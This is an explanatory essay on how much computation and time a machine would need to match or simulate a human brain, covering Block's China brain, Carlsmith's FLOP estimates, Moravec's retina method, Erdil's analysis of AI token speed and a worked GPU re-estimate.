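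Daniel Dennett tied intelligence to speed more directly. He argued that a creature, however complicated, isn't intelligent in any practical sense if it can't work out what is happening around it in time to respond. By that standard, a room that takes millions of years to answer a greeting isn't intelligent.

But whether the room replies fast enough depends on the pace of its surroundings as well as its own. If the questioner and the rest of the world slowed down by the same factor, the replies would arrive on time with every update unchanged. One person would also perform the same updates and reach the same results in 2.7 million years as 86 billion people would in 17 minutes. If speed produced understanding, hiring more clerks would create it. Dennett's view is plausible for coping with the world but less so for understanding a sentence, since someone who takes a week to work out a difficult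 sentence still understands it.

### Block's nation

Ned Block's 1978 thought experiment already divides the work among many people. He imagined the people of China linked by radio to one another and to an artificial body, so that for, say, an hour they were organised like one person's mind. He was arguing against functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in turning inputs into other mental states and behaviour. If functionalism were true, the nation would have a mind like a person's, but Block found it hard to believe that it would have any experiences.

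In the usual version, each person plays one neuron. A billion people are too few for that, so each would need to handle 86 neurons. At one second per update, one second of brain activity would take about 24 hours, and Block's hour would take almost ten years.

The delay matters more here than in the Chinese room. Functionalists define mental states partly by the behaviour they cause, and the artificial body would need about six hours to do what a person does in a quarter of a second. If it touched a flame, it would burn long before it pulled away. A functionalist can therefore deny that the nation is organised like a person in the relevant way.

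Block's defenders can repair the example by slowing the body's surroundings too, or by replacing the people with something faster. The functionalist then has to answer the original question about experience without help from the timing figures.

### Carlsmith's estimate of computing power

Forecasters multiply similar quantities to estimate how powerful a computer must be to match a brain. Carlsmith examined the question for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know when AI systems might be able to do what people can. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods. His unit was the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on two numbers in the format computers use for fractions.

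He calls his main approach the mechanistic method. It counts the operations needed to model what the brain's cells do, starting with spikes arriving at synapses:

operations per second = synapses × spikes per second × operations per spike

Low: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13

High: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17

The firing rates are based mainly on energy estimates such as Lennie's. One operation per spike is enough if a spike only adds the strength of the synapse to the receiving cell's voltage. The figure of 100 operations per spike covers another researcher's estimate of 40 to model how a spike's effect rises and fades, plus a margin for other processes that might matter.

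The neurons also have to decide when to fire. Carlsmith multiplied the cost of several neuron models by 100 billion neurons.

| Neuron model | Operations per neuron per second | Operations per second for the brain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple unit from an AI network, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | 13,000 | About 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which includes the flow of ions | 1.2 million | About 10^17 |
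| Seven-layer network that imitates a cortical cell | 20 billion | About 2 × 10^21 |

He thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is already more detailed than necessary. He gives the last row little weight, partly because it came from a single new study and a smaller network might be enough.

Carlsmith allows up to another 100 operations per spike for learning. Some kinds of learning need far less because they are slow. In adult mice, for example, only 3 to 5 per cent of the spines on dendrites appear or disappear over two weeks. He expects glia and other signalling mechanisms to add little, mainly because neuroscientists treat them as secondary.

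Carlsmith concludes that, given the right software, 10^15 operations per second are more likely than not enough to match the brain at any task, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. Both judgements concern what is enough, which can be far above the minimum. He compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough to cross the river, but a better design might use fewer.

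The estimate has some weaknesses, most of which he acknowledges. Counting every synapse at every millisecond, as some simulations do, would raise the total to between 10^17 and 10^18 before allowing for any complexity. He didn't work out the ranges for synapses and firing decisions independently, so their agreement doesn't show that two methods confirm each other. He began with one operation per spike and noticed that a margin of 10 to 100 times would cover many of the other models. He warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures.

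A commenter under Erdil's post raised a more basic objection in 2024. Operations per second measure the results a user can get from a chip, but when applied to a brain they measure what researchers think is going on inside, and a different process might produce the same behaviour with far less computation. Carlsmith's bridge comparison allows for this, but forecasters who treat 10^15 as the brain's "equivalent" often don't. Erdil replied that the amount of computation needed to run an existing system still matters, even if somebody later finds a way to do the same thing with less.

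### Moravec's retina and other methods

The roboticist Hans Moravec started from a part of the nervous system whose job engineers could already imitate. The retina sends signals along about a million fibres. Moravec reckoned that it detects edges and movement at each of a million points about ten times a second, and that a robot vision program needs around 100 instructions for each detection:

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second

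The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up the retina estimate gives 10^14 instructions per second. That is within Carlsmith's range, but Carlsmith trusts this approach less than the mechanistic method. A program that detects edges may not do everything the retina does, and some later neural-network models of retinal cells need much more computation. Other parts of the brain may also work differently from the retina.

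Scaling up by size makes sense only for total work. Signals in the retina pass through three layers of cells and flow almost entirely in one direction, so the retina's chains of dependent steps are short. A brain 100,000 times as large doesn't need chains 100,000 times as long, and Moravec's calculation doesn't estimate their length.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* measures communication instead of arithmetic. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, is a benchmark for how fast a computer can follow links in a network. Its estimate for the brain is 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. According to Carlsmith, AI Impacts converted this into 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 arithmetic operations per second by assuming that brains have the same ratio of arithmetic to communication as a handful of computers. That assumption is hard to defend, since engineers chose the computers' ratio for other purposes.

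An error in any of these estimates shifts a forecast by less than one might expect, because computing power has tended to grow exponentially:

shift in years = doubling time × log₂(size of the error)

If computing power doubles every 18 months, the factor of 10,000 between the ends of Carlsmith's range shifts a forecast by 20 years. Nick Bostrom's 1998 estimate of 10^17 operations per second assumed that neurons fire 100 times a second. Assuming one spike per second instead would bring his forecast forward by about ten years. A forecaster who accepted the serial estimate would wait 40 years at that pace for one processor to become 86 million times faster, although adding processors could provide most of that speedup immediately.

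Forecasts based on the computation needed to run a brain-like system also leave out the computation needed to produce it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 operations to classify one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. Hardware also isn't always the obstacle. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.

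### Why operations per second don't give a time

All these estimates are throughputs. Two machines with the same throughput can take very different times over the same task. Suppose one has a million processors that each do a billion operations per second, and the other has 10^15 processors that each do one. Both can do 10^15 operations per second. Give them a task with 10^15 operations, 1,000 of which must follow one another:

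First machine: work 1 second, longest chain 1 microsecond

Second machine: work 1 second, longest chain 1,000 seconds

The first finishes in about a second and the second in about 17 minutes. Carlsmith's figure can't distinguish between them.

His estimate also assumes that a machine has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its processors busy. By his account, Japan's Fugaku supercomputer could do about 4 × 10^17 operations per second in 2020, above the top of his range. But a machine can be fast enough for a simulation and still lack the memory for it. Izhikevich's simulation of 100 billion neurons would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synapses, so the program had to regenerate them at every time step.

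### Do gigahertz chips think a million times faster?

Comparing a chip's clock rate with a neuron's firing rate goes straight to latency. A more careful version of that comparison appears in If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It sets a billion clock cycles per second against a fast neuron's 100 spikes, and allows 1,000 transistor operations in a row for every spike:

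1,000,000,000 / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000

On this basis, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. The supplement limits this claim to depth, the number of operations that must happen one after another, and doesn't present it as an estimate of the total computation needed to simulate a brain. The objection that a neuron does far more computation than this therefore applies only if the extra computation has to happen in sequence.

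The calculation is close to the running example, since 1,000 operations at a billion per second take one microsecond. The running example's best case is only 1,000 times faster than a brain because it compares that microsecond with a one-millisecond time step, whereas *If Anyone Builds It* uses the ten milliseconds between a fast neuron's spikes. With five milliseconds per neural step, the speedup would be 5,000 times.

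All three figures assume that every neuron has its own circuit and that signals arrive instantly. If sending messages and waiting added ten microseconds to each one-millisecond step, the advantage would fall from 1,000 to about 90. The argument is a reasonable guide to what physics allows, but not to how fast any existing AI system thinks.

Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (January 2024) is about existing systems. He derives his figure of 50 tokens per second from about 200 matrix multiplications in a row, each taking 100 microseconds.

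Erdil concluded that the AI models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He noted that the brain's estimated 10^15 operations per second would be enough to produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. But this is a throughput, and he had just shown why throughput doesn't determine how fast tokens can follow one another. If a brain needed 200 dependent steps per token at five milliseconds each, it would produce one token per second, however many operations it did in parallel. The chip would produce sequential tokens 50 times faster.

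In the comments, Erdil estimated that 50 tokens per second is perhaps 20 words per second, while a person typing quickly writes about one. He contrasted this factor of 20 with multiplying 32-bit integers, which computers do at least 10 billion times faster than people. The comparison of writing speeds ignores quality, though, and a smaller model produces tokens faster but usually makes more mistakes.

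The figure of 50 tokens per second reflects a choice about cost on the hardware of early 2024, not a physical limit. The smallest multiplications take 4.5 microseconds instead of 100, and 200 of those would take 0.9 milliseconds, or about 1,100 tokens per second. To get near that speed with a large model, an operator would have to spread each multiplication over many chips, leave most of their capacity unused and somehow avoid delays between them. Faster replies to one user therefore reduce the total number of replies.

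One commenter, an engineer who worked on chips for running AI models, took this much further by proposing a separate multiplying circuit for each of a model's 175 billion connections. The circuits would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100 chip. He estimated that at the H100's clock rate, the machine would run one to two million times faster than a brain working at one or two thousand steps per second.

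He also gave a more detailed calculation, in which a person takes 300 milliseconds to respond to an event and the signal passes through about 187 layers of neurons. At ten clock cycles per layer, his machine would need 1,870 cycles. At the H100's 1.755 billion cycles per second, they would take just over a microsecond, about 280,000 times faster than the person.

Erdil objected that signals would take too long to cross so much silicon. A chip with 10^15 multiplying circuits would cover about two square kilometres, and light can cross a kilometre only 300,000 times a second. If a signal had to cross a kilometre at every step, the machine would be at most 300 times faster than a brain that takes 1,000 steps a second. The engineer replied that designers would use thousands of small chips and keep each layer's circuits close together. That would shorten most signal paths, but nobody in the discussion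 worked out how much delay would remain.

Another commenter argued that because a processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and a brain about 0.01, engineers could speed up the brain's computations by running them at a much higher power density. The gap suggests that biology stops far short of the physical limits, but it doesn't measure speed, because some of the extra power goes to less efficient arithmetic. By Erdil's figures, an H100 uses 700 watts to match the throughput of a 20-watt brain.

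A comparison of a model's speed with a person's also has to count the time for every token the model writes, including its reasoning. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it replies performs 200,000 matrix multiplications in a row, which take 20 seconds at the 2024 rate.

### A worked re-estimate

A timing estimate should begin with an exact question. Here it is how long 10,000 GPUs would take to simulate one second of activity in a whole human brain, spike by spike, with synapses that don't change. The time is roughly

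T = W / (chips × useful operations per chip per second) + D

where W is the total number of operations and D is the time taken by the steps that must run in order.

The work has one part for neurons and one for synapses. With middle values for the inputs,

Neurons: 86 billion × 13,000 operations = 1.1 × 10^15

Synapses: 2 × 10^14 × 0.5 spikes × 10 operations = 1.0 × 10^15

Together they make 2.1 × 10^15 operations, about twice the figure that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough.

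A chip's useful speed is best estimated from actual runs, because simulations spend much of their time fetching data and waiting. By the same count, the simulation of 86 billion neurons that took 65 seconds performed about 5 billion operations per second on each GPU. The small cortical network that ran 22.7 times faster than biological time reached about 100 billion on each of its four processors. Both figures are rough, since they depend on how many operations an update and a spike are assumed to take. A middle value of 20 billion is one 50,000th of the 10^15 operations per second that Erdil gives for an H100.

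For the dependent steps, the middle case has 1,000 time steps that each take at least ten microseconds, mostly spent on communication, so D is ten milliseconds. The low case has 1,000 steps of one microsecond each, and the high case has 10,000 steps of 100 microseconds each.

T = 2.1 × 10^15 / (10,000 × 2 × 10^10) + 0.01 ≈ 11 seconds

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

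| Input | Range | Resulting time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons | 62 to 95 billion | 9 to 11 seconds |
| Time for the dependent steps | 1 millisecond to 1 second | 11 to 12 seconds |
| Synapses | 10^14 to 10^15 | 8 to 31 seconds |
| Spikes per neuron per second | 0.16 to 4 | 7 to 46 seconds |
| Operations per spike at a synapse | 1 to 100 | 6 to 56 seconds |
| Useful operations per chip per second | 100 billion to 5 billion | 2 to 42 seconds |
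| Operations per neuron per second | 5,000 to 1.2 million | 7 seconds to 9 minutes |

The run takes a third of a second if every input has its most favourable value, and nearly three hours if every input has its least favourable.

The choice of neuron model has by far the largest effect. Moving from a simple voltage model to Hodgkin–Huxley multiplies the computation time by about 70, and imitating each cell with a seven-layer network would raise it to about three months. The number of neurons, the one figure chosen carefully in most serial estimates, changes the time by about a fifth.

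Depth hardly matters on a machine of this size, because the work takes about 1,000 times as long as the dependent steps. The two times would be equal at around 10 million chips, and adding chips beyond that would help less and less.

Asking how much computation a task needs, rather than how much it takes to simulate a brain doing it, can change the estimate more than changing any input within these ranges. A person takes about half a second to name a picture, and by the middle estimate, simulating half a second of brain activity takes about 10^15 operations. ResNet-152 classifies a picture with about 10^10, a hundred thousand times fewer. But it passes the picture through 152 layers in sequence, not far from the hundred or so neural steps a person has time for.
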